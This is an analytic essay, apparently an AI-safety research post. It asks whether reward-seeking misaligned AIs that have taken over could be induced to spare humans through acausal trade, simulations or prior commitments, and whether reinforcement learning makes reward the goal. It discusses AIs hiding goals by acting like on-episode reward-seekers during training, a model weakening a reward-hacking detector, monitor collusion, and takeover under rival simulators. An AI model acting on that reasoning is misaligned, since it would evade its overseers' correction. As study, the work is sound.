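An AI won't get one of these formulas from real training, and "my reward" could cover more or less than one register. Redwood Research describes each action as having a set of terminal allies, the actions that unconditionally work towards the same thing. If an AI wants return on its current action, the set contains only that action, but if it wants reward on the episode, the set contains every action that shares the reward. That may be many actions, because engineers can combine the work from many separate transcripts into a single score.

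A self that lasts for only one action is less odd than it sounds, because Lewis needs something similar for people. In his example, an insomniac knows which night it is and that he is awake for all of it, but still wonders what time it is. Lewis says that the one who wonders is a momentary slice of the man, which doesn't know where in the night it is.

Two instances of an AI don't necessarily help each other just because they share weights. Suppose a company uses one instance to monitor another for misbehaviour. If the monitor wants reward on its own episode, Redwood Research expects it to report the other instance, at least while developers can still recognise the misbehaviour themselves, because reporting may earn reward and covering up earns nothing. It is hard to see why such an AI would help an instance in another universe.

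An AI that wants reward only for the current episode is an on-episode reward-seeker. A beyond-episode reward-seeker wants it for some larger self, such as every instance that runs on the same weights. (*Beyond-episode* has a broader sense too. *Two concepts of an episode*, a section of a longer study of scheming AIs, applies it to any goal that extends past the period to which training directly responds, including a wish for a company's long-term profit.)

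A model may well start out with the larger self, which includes its other instances. The text it learns from usually refers to an AI in the singular, by the model's name, and companies often train a consistent character into all of a model's instances before most of the reinforcement learning begins. There is a little evidence for this. Researchers deliberately made a model prone to reward hacking, then asked it to write instructions for a reward-hacking detector, and it reasoned about how to weaken them. The detector would never run on that episode, so the model seems to have been trying to protect other episodes. Because this model was built to misbehave, the case is weak evidence about ordinary models.

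Training can instead work against the wider goal of getting reward beyond the episode when episodes affect one another. Suppose engineers ask a model, in a separate episode, to confess any cheating in the work it has just done, and they score the confession for honesty. A beyond-episode reward-seeker may hide the trick so that other instances can keep using it, and it gets a lower score for the confession. Or suppose several instances work on the same code and engineers score each on its own part. An instance that neglects its part to help with another's loses reward. If episodes don't affect one another, this pressure disappears and the wider goal can survive without any effort by the AI.

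Where they do touch, training could shrink the AI's concern to the current episode, or it could teach the AI to guard its goal by acting like an on-episode reward-seeker until training is over. Shrinking looks easier, because the two goals are so alike that a small change in what the AI takes itself to be would turn one into the other. A beyond-episode reward-seeker also faces more temptation during training than a paperclip AI, which knows it can't make any paperclips there and so has no reason to take risks. The reward-seeker gets constant chances to help its siblings, and training can correct it each time it takes one.

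Guarding also has some advantages. A reward-seeker already pays close attention to how people oversee it, so it has most of the skill it needs to hide a goal. An on-episode reward-seeker would probably reveal itself in an honest test, and developers may then discard it.

A tentative 2026 forecast for models deployed in the near future divides reward-seekers into 55% on-episode, 25% beyond-episode that guard their goal, and 20% beyond-episode that don't. It doesn't estimate how many AIs will be reward-seekers. The on-episode share is largest mainly because near-future models probably won't be very good at guarding their goals, their sense of self seems easy to change, and some contact between episodes is likely. Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally expressed concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identified with the single instance.

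### Siblings here and copies elsewhere

On those figures, 45% of reward-seekers would care about more than the current episode, but payment from another universe wouldn't necessarily work on all of them. An AI that wants reward for "everything running on my weights" might mean the particular file on its company's servers and whatever runs from it, or it might mean that pattern of numbers wherever it exists. During training, the two meanings cover the same instances, because every instance the AI could help or harm runs from the company's file. Training also can't directly reward or punish an attitude to other universes, since nothing that happens there reaches the training algorithm. The AI might end up with either meaning, or with no settled view until somebody offers it such a payment.

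If it means the pattern, the payers still have to get the pattern right. The fourth AI counted every AI of its design, which is a broad standard. If only exact copies count, the payers need the weights themselves. A branch that split off before the training run would very probably have ended up with different weights, because small random differences add up during training. A branch that split off later, in which the humans caught the AI just before its takeover, would have the same weights. Oesterheld is generally fairly relaxed about precision, because if the values of different civilisations lie close together, someone who aims at one and misses slightly will benefit another. But a slightly inexact copy might benefit nobody, because an AI that cares only about exact copies of itself wouldn't care about that one.

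The AI would also have to reason in a way that allows acausal trade. In a second post, Redwood Research (2026) argued that a reward-seeker that cooperated with other episodes because it took its own choice as evidence about theirs would be willing to give up some reward on the current episode, and training would remove the habit. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* reports the result in its title from an experiment on a language model. So the pressures that narrow an AI's concern to one episode may also make it worse at acausal trade, and an AI would need to avoid both effects.

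### Whether reflection would widen the self

After a takeover, the AI would have plenty of time to think about its goals, and it might find a narrow definition of itself hard to defend. Engineers chose where its episode begins and ends, so it might find that boundary arbitrary. It might sympathise with the AIs in other episodes, or decide that egoism makes no sense.

Wei Dai makes this idea more precise by asking how anyone could design a selfish agent, and describes three designs. The first values its own perceptions, as AIXI does. The second values certain states of the world, and its designers write a detailed description of the agent into its goal from the start. The third starts out caring about everyone, and each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. After enough observations, it cares only about itself and any exact duplicates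 that have seen everything it has.

The first and third designs are unstable. In a simple case from the discussion under Wei Dai's post, someone is about to copy an egoist and then let one of the two choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. Beforehand, the egoist has an even chance of turning out to be either one. It can expect $\tfrac12 \times 1 = 0.5$ units if the chooser takes the single unit and $\tfrac12 \times 2 = 1$ if the chooser gives the two units away, so it wants the chooser to be generous. After the copying, the chooser knows which one it is and takes the single unit. An egoist that foresees this would rather turn itself into some other kind of agent before the copying.

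This is a real reason to widen the self, but only to include copies that have yet to be made. The egoist gains by caring about those copies because it might turn out to be one of them. By its present standards, it gains nothing from starting to care about a copy that has existed in another universe all along. An AI that judges changes to its goals by its current goals would therefore stop widening them before they included copies in the payers' universe.

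Wei Dai thinks an AI of the third design would freeze its values, turning itself into the second design with a fixed copy of whatever it cared about at that moment. Freezing keeps the self narrow. A human in the same position might instead decide that it had been a mistake to let observations change what they valued, and rewind to an earlier state. Rewinding to before the first observation gets rid of selfishness altogether. Wei Dai doesn't know whether freezing or rewinding is right, for people or in general.

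Nothing obliges an AI to rewind. Lewis's gods already know all the facts about the world, so if one of them wanted to be on the tallest mountain, no further fact about the world would show him that he was wrong to want it. The register AI could likewise know that its episode has an arbitrary boundary and that exact copies of it exist elsewhere, and still want its own number to be high. People have similar preferences. Oesterheld notes that most people in rich countries would save a child drowning in a nearby pond but give rather little to charity, and that those who give prefer local causes even though the money would do more good in poorer countries. Finnveden, who takes cooperation with distant agents unusually seriously, reports that learning how large the future might be had already shifted the balance from selfish to altruistic motives about as far as an abstract argument could.

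Humans are imperfect evidence here, since nearly all of them start with some concern for others and a pure register AI has none. If anything, that makes the AI less likely to expand what it counts as itself, because its reflection would have no such concern to build on.

An AI's concern could also widen so far that the trade would not matter. An AI that came to care about every AI of its design could be paid in registers, like the fourth AI. But if it rewound all the way and cared about everyone, it would also care about the people on Earth and have a reason to spare them without payment.

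## Payment through simulations and prior commitments

If people in the human branch simulate Earth in enough detail and an AI takes over the simulation, that AI will assume that its register is on Earth, where nobody in another universe can reach it. The register is really a few bytes of memory in a computer that the payers own, and they can set it to any number they like. An AI that has taken over Earth will probably make the same assumption, and it could be wrong because it could be in such a simulation.

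### From anthropic capture to ten planets

Matolcsi traces this idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted in 2007 on SL4, an early online forum about superhuman AI, and develops it into a detailed plan in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls it anthropic capture. "Anthropic" here refers to reasoning about one's own place in the world, such as whether one is inside a simulation. An AI that takes this possibility seriously may start doing what it thinks the simulators want, even if there are none.

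Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, has argued that ideas like this won't save anyone. He argues, for example, that humans with today's technology can't fool a superintelligence with a simulation, and that simulators can't expect to get half a universe by offering less than that in return. Matolcsi accepts both points. Under the plan, the simulations are run by people who have already aligned their AI and settled a large part of their universe, and they offer the AI ten planets in return for one.

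The payers run many simulations of societies that are about to build powerful AI. Each simulation only has to fool an AI that is clever enough to take over its world but hasn't had time to build much cleverer successors. If computer simulations are too crude, they can set aside real planets, surround them with fake stars, and wait for life there to evolve and build an AI.

When an AI takes over one of these worlds, the payers watch what it does next. To earn the planets, it must prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI and otherwise leave the humans unharmed. It must also change its own code so that it will never harm them and will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, intervening only to stop them from wiping themselves out. It must do this before it becomes clever or well informed enough to work out whether it is in a simulation. The payers then check that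 the change will bind the AI and its successors. If they are satisfied, they reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe, which it can use for anything except torture. If the AI harms the humans or starts testing whether its world is real, the payers stop it and give it at most a server to run on.

The deadline exists because the payers want to influence the AI in base reality, the world outside any simulation. Once that AI has changed its code, it can colonise the rest of its universe. As it spreads, it will become more confident that nobody would bother to simulate such a large world, but by then it can no longer go back on its promise.

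### Different terms for an AI that wants reward

Ten planets are not much use to an AI that wants only to survive, to protect its reward signal, or to finish some hard but limited task. Matolcsi would pay such an AI in survival and ask for more in return. It should build a successor that is aligned with humanity, apart from a built-in duty to protect the old AI, and then hand over power to it. The payers offer these chances of survival:

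| What the AI does after taking over the simulation | Its chance of survival |
|---|---|
| Hands power to a successor aligned with humanity | 100% |
| Keeps power but guarantees the humans' safety and freedom on Earth | 50% |
| Harms the humans unnecessarily | at most 25% |

The last figure isn't zero because Matolcsi wants the AI to be better off for having been created, whatever it does. The reasons are partly moral and partly to keep the offer from counting as a threat, since a sophisticated AI might refuse on principle to give in to threats. Another rule covers an AI that could have schemed but instead lets its engineers align it through training. The payers save a copy from before its values changed, revive it outside the simulation, and reward it at least as well as an AI that took over and then handed over power. Without this rule, the plan would give AIs a reason to take over.

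Matolcsi thinks an AI with such limited wants is easier to bargain with than a paperclip maximiser, which can use every planet it can reach. A paperclip maximiser may even object to a delay. Matolcsi cites Toby Ord's calculation that the expansion of the universe carries about three galaxies out of reach every year, and three galaxies are worth far more than ten planets. The register AI needs some memory, a power supply and protection. An extra planet would make its register only slightly safer, and distant galaxies are of no use to it, but if someone switched it off, it would lose the only thing it wants.

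### The odds at which each AI accepts

Let $q$ be the probability, by the AI's own estimate, that it is in one of the payers' simulations. If a paperclip maximiser spares the humans, it gains ten planets if it is in a simulation and loses one if it is in base reality. It spares them when

$$10q > 1 - q, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q > \tfrac{1}{11}.$$

This is slightly lower than the 10% from the earlier sum, because a planet inside a simulation contains no real paperclips and the AI loses nothing by giving it up.

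Now take the register AI, and suppose again that living humans in base reality add one in a million to its risk of losing its register. In a simulation, sparing them raises its chance of keeping the register from 25% to 50%. It spares them when

$$0.25\,q > 0.000001\,(1 - q),$$

or when $q$ is above about four in a million. The paperclip maximiser needs odds more than twenty thousand times higher.

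The difference is even larger when the payers ask the AI to hand over everything. Suppose that handing power to a human-aligned successor would add 1 percentage point to the register AI's risk in base reality, since it would then depend on someone else for protection. In a simulation, handing over raises its chance of survival from 50% to 100%. It prefers handing over to only sparing the humans when $0.5q > 0.01(1-q)$, or when $q$ is above about 2%. So a 2% chance of being in a simulation could be enough for the humans to get the whole universe back. A paperclip maximiser would want at least a comparable universe in exchange. Even if the payers gave up all of theirs, it would accept only if it thought it was more likely than not to be in a simulation.

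The figures for the register AI depend on the values of one in a million and 1%, which are only illustrations. If the humans had a realistic way of destroying the register, the threshold would rise in proportion to the risk from sparing them. At a risk of one in a hundred, it would be close to 4%.

### Where simulation and acausal trade come apart

Matolcsi seems right to equate the simulation plan with acausal trade when the AI is a paperclip maximiser that treats its own choice as evidence about what similar AIs choose. Suppose the AI knows it is in base reality. If it spares its humans, its simulated counterpart probably spares the simulated humans too, and the payers then hand over ten planets for paperclips. The AI values those paperclips as much as its own, so it doesn't need to wonder which of the two AIs it is.

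The register AI does need to wonder. If it knows that it is in base reality, a full register in the simulation is worth nothing to it, because that register belongs to another AI. Its only incentive is the chance that it is the one in the simulation. In that case the payers own the hardware it runs on and can change its register by ordinary causes. The value it places on an action $a$ is

$$V(a) = (1-q)\,u(a) + q\,s(a),$$

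where $u(a)$ is its chance of keeping a full register in base reality and $s(a)$ is the chance that the payers would give it in a simulation. The payers have no influence over $u$, just as before, but they choose $s$.

Premise 3 is still true of the AI in base reality, but that AI doesn't know that it is in base reality. Like one of Lewis's gods, it could know every fact about the world, including exactly how many simulations the payers run, and still not know whether it is in one. The objection's first three premises can therefore all be true of the AI on Earth, and it may still spare its humans for a payment that only its counterparts will receive. The objection works only if the AI is also confident of where it is.

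An AI that takes no account of correlated choices can also respond to the chance that it is in a simulation. This is why Matolcsi would actually run the simulations, although several commenters under the post consider them a distraction from the underlying trade. A paperclip maximiser that adds up expected paperclips has no preference between a million simulations that pay ten planets each and a single one that pays ten million. For the register AI, the number of simulations matters. A single simulation with a large payment would have very little effect on its choice, because its register can't be more than full.

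Suppose only one civilisation in a million aligns its AI, AIs take over all the others, and each successful civilisation runs $N$ simulations. If the AI thinks it is equally likely to be any of the young AIs in its apparent situation, then $q/(1-q)$ is about $N/1{,}000{,}000$. The paperclip maximiser spares its humans once $N$ passes 100,000, in exchange for a million planets in total. The register AI spares them once $N$ passes about four, and each of those simulations has to offer it only a chance of continued existence on a server.

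Soares suspects the odds are much worse. Matolcsi quotes a rough calculation in which humanity is 75 even-odds quantum coincidences away from success, so the surviving branches have about $2^{-75}$ of the weight of the others. At those odds, a paperclip maximiser would want about $4 \times 10^{22}$ planets, and Soares concludes that survivors who spent everything they had would struggle to buy a single star for the losers. The register AI would need about $1.5 \times 10^{17}$ simulations, which would take a great deal of computing but wouldn't require the payers to give away any planets. Matolcsi also thinks the 75 coincidences are the wrong measure, because the payers could come from a branch that split off two hundred years ago and had better luck with its people and institutions.

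In an infinite universe, there may be infinitely many young AIs both inside and outside simulations, and Matolcsi concedes that it is unclear whether simply counting them still works. The alternative is to give each situation a weight, or "measure", but nobody has settled how to calculate it. Matolcsi falls back on the real planets with fake stars, since there is no obvious reason to give them less weight than Earth.

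The payers also have to run the AI rather than just predict it. If they predicted its behaviour by studying its code, without running anything like it, there would be no second register for the AI to think might be its own. Either method would work for a paperclip maximiser. Armstrong once held that it shouldn't matter whether someone simulates an agent or predicts it in another way, but he had rejected this view by the time of a 2017 post on LessWrong.

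### Late payment and simulated registers

An AI that wants reward only on its current episode may not care about surviving indefinitely. If the payers watch the AI for a simulated year and then offer it a long life, the offer may come after the episode it cares about has ended.

The payers can avoid this problem by pausing the simulation after the AI takes the last action of the episode. They can then spend as long as they like judging what it did, and write a number in the register before resuming the simulation. No time passes for the AI during the pause. They would have to change Matolcsi's terms, replacing the three chances of survival with the same three chances of a maximum reward on the current episode. They would also have to guess what the AI regards as its current episode, which is difficult if it has been acting on its own since the takeover. If it chooses each action only for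 the reward that action brings, they would need to attach a reward to every step.

An AI might instead care only about an unsimulated register. It would give no weight to anything the payers do in a simulation and would choose as if $q$ were zero, so they couldn't pay it through an ordinary computer simulation. Such a goal is coherent. Oesterheld's Namuhs, who don't count simulated Namuhs, have a goal of this kind.

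The payers could instead use the real planets with fake stars. An AI that grew up on one would have a physical register, which the payers could fill. The AI would need an even narrower goal to escape this, perhaps one that excludes any register that somebody secretly watches.

It is also hard to see how an AI would come to have a goal that excludes simulated registers. If it is in a simulation, its training happened there too, so every reward that shaped its goals was a number in a simulated register. An AI that discovered this might conclude that its reward had never been real, or equally that its reward had always been the simulated one. Training inside a single world can't favour either conclusion, because both lead to the same behaviour in that world.

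### An AI that doesn't believe it

The AI might refuse to give up something tangible for simulators it has never seen. Matolcsi guesses that such an AI wouldn't manage the complicated plot a takeover needs, but admits that some people are shrewd about politics and deception and would never take a simulation argument seriously. AIs could be like that too.

At least some AIs will probably consider the possibility without being prompted. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which studies AIs trained to predict their observations, points out that an AI that searches very generally for explanations of its data will come across the simulation hypothesis as a side effect. An AI could consider the hypothesis without acting on it, but the register AI would need to give it only a few chances in a million to act. Assigning a lower probability to something so hard to check would take unusual confidence.

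An AI could also take the simulation hypothesis seriously and still decide to ignore it. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) is about flaws in reasoning that could help people control a very capable AI. It suggests that such an AI may expect to do best by pursuing its goal without regard for simulators. This can make sense for a paperclip maximiser, which could gain a whole universe in base reality but only a few planets in a simulation. It should then make its large decisions mostly to suit base reality, even if it thinks it is probably in a simulation. This reasoning doesn't work for the register AI, because it values a full register equally in both.

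*Achilles Heels* also warns that the belief may fade if no simulator ever intervenes. Suppose the register AI starts with $q$ at 1%, and thinks that simulators would have revealed themselves within a year with 99% probability. After a year in which nothing happens, its estimate falls to

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.01}{0.01 \times 0.01 + 0.99} \approx 0.0001.$$

One in ten thousand is still about 25 times the threshold for an AI that values its own reward. A paperclip maximiser that began at 50% would drop to about 1%, well below the one in eleven it needs, so Matolcsi's early deadline matters much more for the maximiser.

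Some reward-seekers might ignore base reality instead. A conditioning fitness-seeker always acts as though it were still in training. After a takeover, nobody in base reality is left to score it, so its choices can affect its reward only if somebody outside its apparent world is scoring them. That could be the payers, or its original developers running an elaborate test, so the AI has to judge who is scoring it and what they want.

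### Rival simulators

The scorer might not be friendly to humans. Redwood Research recounts a speculative case from Joe Carlsmith in which an AI that cares only about the near future believes it is in a simulation run by a later AI that has already taken over. The simulation is designed to reward the earlier AI for working towards takeover. *Conditioning Predictive Models* describes a similar danger, in which a hostile superintelligence runs many simulations of a predictor to influence what it predicts.

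Alex Mallen of Redwood Research considers it plausible, though quite uncertain, that such rivals could sway a reward-seeker without communicating with it. Whoever ends up in power will probably reward past AIs for the behaviour they wanted, because doing so takes so few resources. They might find the original AI's records and assign it a late reward, or they might use anthropic capture. If the AI expects its developers to lose, it may try to please the likely winners instead.

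Let $h$ be the probability that the register AI is in a simulation run by people who reward it for sparing humans, and $k$ the probability that it is in one run by a rival who rewards it equally well for killing them. The AI then spares them when

$$0.25\,h > 0.25\,k + 0.000001\,(1 - h - k),$$

which is roughly when $h$ exceeds $k$ by four in a million. At $h = 1\%$ and $k = 2\%$ it kills them, although $h$ is about 2,500 times the original threshold. The low threshold is reassuring only if the friendly simulators have no serious competition.

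One commenter under Matolcsi's post expects hostile simulations to outnumber friendly ones. If AIs win in nine branches out of ten and every winner runs a thousand simulations, the ratio is nine to one. Matolcsi answers that running a simulation takes few resources and that the hard part is outbidding humanity's payment to the AI inside it. Some humans would give up far more than a planet to save Earth, while an AI that wants as much as possible of some resource would not. This answer is reasonable when the payment is planets, but it fails for the register AI, because filling a register takes almost no resources and a rival can match any offer. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes that developers take advantage of how easily such preferences are satisfied, but the developers' enemies could do the same.

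A rival AI that has taken over might want to encourage takeovers in general, or takeovers by AIs that share its goals, but neither motive gives it much reason to reward killing humans once the takeover is complete. A reward-seeker that is unsure who is watching could satisfy the rivals by taking over and the friendly simulators by then leaving the humans alone. The rivals are a bigger obstacle to Matolcsi's more ambitious bargain, because a rival that wants AIs in charge will not reward an AI for handing power to a successor aligned with humanity.

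Matolcsi adds that the descendants of humans have at least as good a reason as unaligned AIs to simulate Earth at this point in history, and probably a better one. Other beings could have reasons nobody has thought of. The AI might then become so uncertain about what its simulators want that it returns to its original plan, but Matolcsi thinks it unlikely that many other candidate simulators will be about as probable as a successful humanity.

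The young AI could also try to outdo the payers by planning to conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times and give all the copies eternal life. If most young AIs in its position were in such simulations, it would have less reason to please anyone else. Matolcsi isn't sure what to make of this strategy. It looks self-defeating for a register AI that cares only about its own register. Once that AI has conquered the universe, it gains nothing from filling its copies' registers, so it won't run the simulations. A young AI that understands its own goal can foresee this, so it has no reason to think it is in such a simulation. An AI that values every register of its design would run the simulations.

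Developers could try to keep rivals from influencing their AI by training it to respond only to the developers' own rewards. In one method that Redwood Research describes, several people each write a different reward function, engineers train a separate copy of the AI on each one in situations that look identical, and the company deploys only the copy trained on the developers' function. If this worked, the AI would have less reason to care about hostile simulators. It might also stop caring about friendly ones, unless it counted the successful humans of another branch as its developers.

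### Deals made before the AI knows its branch

All of this depends on the AI being unsure whether it is in a simulation. An AI that is certain it is in base reality could still have a reason to spare its humans if it could have agreed to do so earlier, when it didn't know how things would turn out.

The standard illustration is a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor gives an agent \$10,000, but only if the agent would have paid \$100 on tails. If it lands tails, the predictor asks for the \$100. Before the toss, being the kind of agent that pays is worth

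$$\tfrac12 \times \$10{,}000 - \tfrac12 \times \$100 = \$4{,}950$$

on average. Once the coin has landed tails, paying just means losing \$100. An updateless agent follows the policy it would have chosen before learning which situation it is in, so it pays.

Now suppose that an AI comes out of training wanting its own register to stay full, and that its branch then splits in two. In one branch, humans catch the AI just before it takes over. In the other, it wins. The humans who catch it study its code to find out whether it would have spared people if it had won. If so, they fill its register and keep it running, and if not, they switch it off. Before the split, suppose the AI gives each outcome a probability of one half. Sparing humans after a win again adds one in a million to its risk:

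| Policy if it wins | Value before the split | Value after it has won |
|---|---|---|
| Spare the humans | 0.9999995 | 0.999999 |
| Kill them | 0.5 | 1 |

The AI would accept the deal before the split, but after winning it would rather break the deal, because the register that the humans filled now belongs to another AI. It has valued "my register" throughout, but the split changes which register that is. The egoist in the earlier example likewise wanted its copies to be generous only until it knew which copy it was.

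If the AI is updateless, it spares the humans even when it is certain that it has won and that nobody is simulating it. It only has to judge its policy from a point at which either register might have turned out to be its own, so it doesn't have to care about the other AI's register. Premise 3 is true in this case, but the payment still works. The earlier calculation, which showed that distant planets make no difference to a reward-seeker, compared outcomes for an AI that already knew where it was.

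An ordinary causal reasoner could do the same if it thought of the deal in time. Before the split, it could rewrite its code so that it would spare humans after a win. Both branches would inherit the new code, and the humans who caught the AI could read it. Armstrong notes that causal reasoners would do this clumsily, binding themselves only for predictors who examine them after the change. That is enough here, because the humans would read the code after the change. An AI that wants reward only on an episode that ends before the split would gain nothing from the deal, since neither outcome affects that reward.

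*Non-myopia stories* lists acausal trade as one of six ways an otherwise short-sighted model could come to act as though it cared about more than its immediate reward. Training may well discourage acausal trade, as it can discourage giving up reward for the sake of other episodes.

The people who make the payment have a similar problem with their own later selves. Matolcsi wants to commit to the payment in advance because the fear that motivates it will fade. A million years after a successful outcome, with friends and family safe, ten planets for a simulated AI may look like a waste. A commenter objects that people today have no way to bind their future selves, and compares the promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi replies that an adult probably would keep a childhood vow to spend one hundred-millionth of a fortune that way. Another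 commenter suggests that a young AI would put the chance of payment at about one half. That would halve its estimate of $q$, which could matter a good deal to a paperclip maximiser close to its threshold but hardly at all to the register AI.

### Agreements older than the AI

Armstrong doubts that an agent has any reason to honour a deal that it hears about too late. Suppose a causal reasoner first considers counterfactual mugging when the predictor tells it that the coin landed tails. If it had thought of the problem earlier, it would have turned itself into an agent that pays. It was lucky not to have done so, and Armstrong sees no reason for it to pay now, when it has nothing to gain.

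Armstrong makes the same point with arithmetic. If the predictor replaces the coin with the fact that 17 × 19 = 323, the agent may be briefly unsure of the product. It could commit itself to paying during that moment, but the sensible thing is to check the multiplication.

An agent can usually prepare for deals like this by changing itself early, but not if the deal had to be made before it existed. Armstrong imagines the predictor telling an agent that it had an even chance of being born with completely different values, and asking it to do something for those other values as its side of an agreement between the two possible agents. He writes that "never-existence insurance always arrives too late", because the agent knows which values it has from the first moment of its life and so never stands to gain from agreeing.

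The timing of the split creates a difficulty for the distant humans. In the example of the split, the AI already existed and wanted its register full before the branches separated. If the payers' branch split off two hundred years earlier, as Matolcsi prefers, there was never a time when this AI could have ended up in either branch. But if the branches separate only after training, Soares's worry becomes more serious, because the outcome may be nearly fixed by then and the successful branches very thin. The simulation plan avoids this difficulty because the payers can simulate a young AI however long ago their history separated from its own, as long as the AI can't tell the simulation from its real situation.

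Some dispute that an agent must have existed at the time of the agreement. A fully updateless agent would ask what policy looks best from a standpoint that includes people and AIs who never existed in its own branch, and it could honour a deal for that reason. Armstrong answers that an agent that didn't start out updateless would never gain by becoming so. Supporters of updateless reasoning disagree about how far to take it. One commenter under Matolcsi's post still prefers updateless decision theory to any other specific approach but no longer fully endorses it, and worries that AIs built with it may never find a reason to give it up. If both dispositions are stable, reflection won't necessarily move an AI from one to the other, and what it does will depend on which one it started with.

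*Open Problems with Myopia* considers a deployed AI that wonders whether it would exist if it didn't defer to the values of earlier versions of itself. If it concludes that deferring makes its existence more likely, it may defer, especially if it gives up little by deferring partially. It might reason this way even if nobody had simulated it. An AI that cared only about immediate reward would ignore the question and take the reward. Armstrong allows that an agent could benefit from an agreement made before it existed if it were unsure whether it was the real agent or a simulation that someone had run earlier to negotiate that agreement.

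## Whether training makes reward the goal: the arguments

The distant humans need simulations or prior commitments only if the AI on Earth wants its own reward and nothing else. Premise 4 is that misaligned AIs will want only their own reward. This can seem true almost by definition, since reinforcement learning is designed to increase the reward a policy gets, and textbooks describe the agent's job as maximising reward.

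Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, still believed that training makes reward the goal after writing a PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argued instead that training uses reward to change a policy, and that the resulting policy can have a goal other than reward.

### What one update does

Policy-gradient methods, which engineers commonly use on language models, adjust a model's weights directly so that actions with good scores become more likely. Let $J(\theta)$ be the average return of a policy with weights $\theta$. With one score per episode and no discounting, the direction that raises $J$ fastest is

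$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t G_t\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right],$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$, and $G_t$ is the return on that action. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to move the weights to make the action more likely. The algorithm can't calculate the average exactly, so it samples some attempts and takes a small step for each action:

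$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is a number that the engineers choose.

Suppose a policy has a single weight $\theta$ and two possible actions. When asked for the median of a list, it can either sort the list before picking the middle number or skip the sorting. Its chance of sorting is $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The gradient term is $1-p$ if it sorts and $-p$ if it doesn't. The weight starts at $\theta = 0$, so $p = 1/2$. The learning rate is $\alpha = 1$, which is far too high for real training but keeps the numbers readable.

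Suppose the model sorts and scores 0.8. The weight changes by $1 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, and the chance of sorting next time rises from 50% to about 60%. If it skips the sorting and scores 0.3 instead, the weight changes by $1 \times 0.3 \times (-0.5) = -0.15$, and the chance of sorting drops to about 46%. Even a poor score makes the action behind it more likely, as long as the score is positive. Sorting still becomes more likely in the long run because it changes the weight by a larger amount. *ExecVerify* compares each score with the average, so a below-average score counts as negative and both outcomes make sorting more likely.

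After enough rounds, the policy's one weight is a large positive number, so it nearly always sorts. The score of 0.8 only set the size of a step, and a score of 0.4 with twice the learning rate would have produced exactly the same policy. If the engineers stop training and then rewrite the tests so that only unsorted answers pass, the policy will keep sorting, because nothing in it refers to the tests.

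The example shows only that the update doesn't itself add a concept of reward or a desire for it. A large trained model could still have either, since a large network can represent reward and a single weight can't. If a large model ends up wanting reward, it is because something in the model was already computing what would earn reward, and the updates strengthened it.

### Turner's argument

Turner's argument is about reward optimizers, defined as agents that get a lot of reward and also reliably prefer reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, a reward optimizer would rather get the reward without eating pizza than eat pizza without getting the reward. The definition concerns choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward at all. It is also fairly demanding, since the paperclip AI that seeks a high score to protect its goals stops meeting it as soon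 as the score is no longer useful.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, most of its processing is about where the rubbish is, how to grip it, and where the bin stands. These computations led to the button press, so the resulting weight update strengthens them. Later the robot learns, correctly, that the button changes its weights. Turner asks why it would then want to press the button. Pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press it again, but the robot has never chosen an action in order to get an update, so training has not strengthened any habit of doing so.

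A robot that steers towards clean rooms may even have a reason to avoid the reward button, since it can foresee that it would stop cleaning if it got hooked. Turner thinks most people don't wirehead for the same reason. By the time they understand what a drug would do to them, they care about their friends or their dogs, and they don't want to stop caring.

One objection is that the robot might happen to think "clearing this up will get me reward" early in training, and that the update would strengthen this thought along with the others. Turner replies that a robot working in a blue room might equally think "clearing this up will lead to the wall being blue", yet nobody expects it to become obsessed with blue walls. This reply seems too quick, because the thought about walls will stop being useful once the robot works in rooms of other colours. Reward, however, comes with success in every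 room and every task. Turner allows for something like this. If a model trains on mazes and sonnets, each task strengthens its own skills only in its own setting, while both could strengthen a tendency to think about reward.

Another objection is that engineers keep the policies that score well, so they must end up with policies that aim to score well. Turner points out that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but few of the humans it produced aim to do that. Selecting for reward selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies it. If a robot gets reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours robots that seek reward, robots that seek the goal, and robots that seek red things.

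Turner also has to account for mathematical proofs that some algorithms converge on the best possible policy for their reward function. Such a policy would cross the world to take cocaine if cocaine were rewarding enough. But the proofs require the agent to explore everything, and an AI that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. A real agent never visits most of the situations where getting the most reward and doing the task require different actions, so it never learns in training which actions are rewarded there.

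In a September 2023 note, Turner restricted the essay to "the model-free policy gradient setting". A model-free algorithm learns which actions are rewarded without learning to predict their consequences. Turner thought the main lessons would probably apply to other algorithms, but that the choice of algorithm could affect which values an agent develops. The essay doesn't analyse models trained on large amounts of text before reinforcement learning. Turner also expects capable AIs to care about reward to some degree, as many people care about pleasure, and denies only that it will be their main motive. An AI with such mixed motives would not support premise 4, that misaligned AIs will want nothing but their own reward.

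### Agents that plan

Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, thinks the restriction to model-free training is a much bigger concession than it seems. In Gwern's example, only one of two levers gives a reward. If engineers train a simple network that receives no information, it learns to pull the left lever because doing so has been rewarded. If they then swap the levers and stop training, it pulls the left one forever, just as the sorting policy goes on sorting.

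Now suppose they use the same algorithm on a network with a memory, swap the levers from time to time during training, and let the network see what each pull pays. After the next swap it pulls the wrong lever a few times and then changes over, although its weights are frozen. Say the good lever pays 80% of the time, the bad one pays 20% of the time, and there is one chance in a thousand that a swap has just happened. A pull that pays nothing is four times as likely with the bad lever as with the good one. After $n$ failures in a row, the odds of a swap are about

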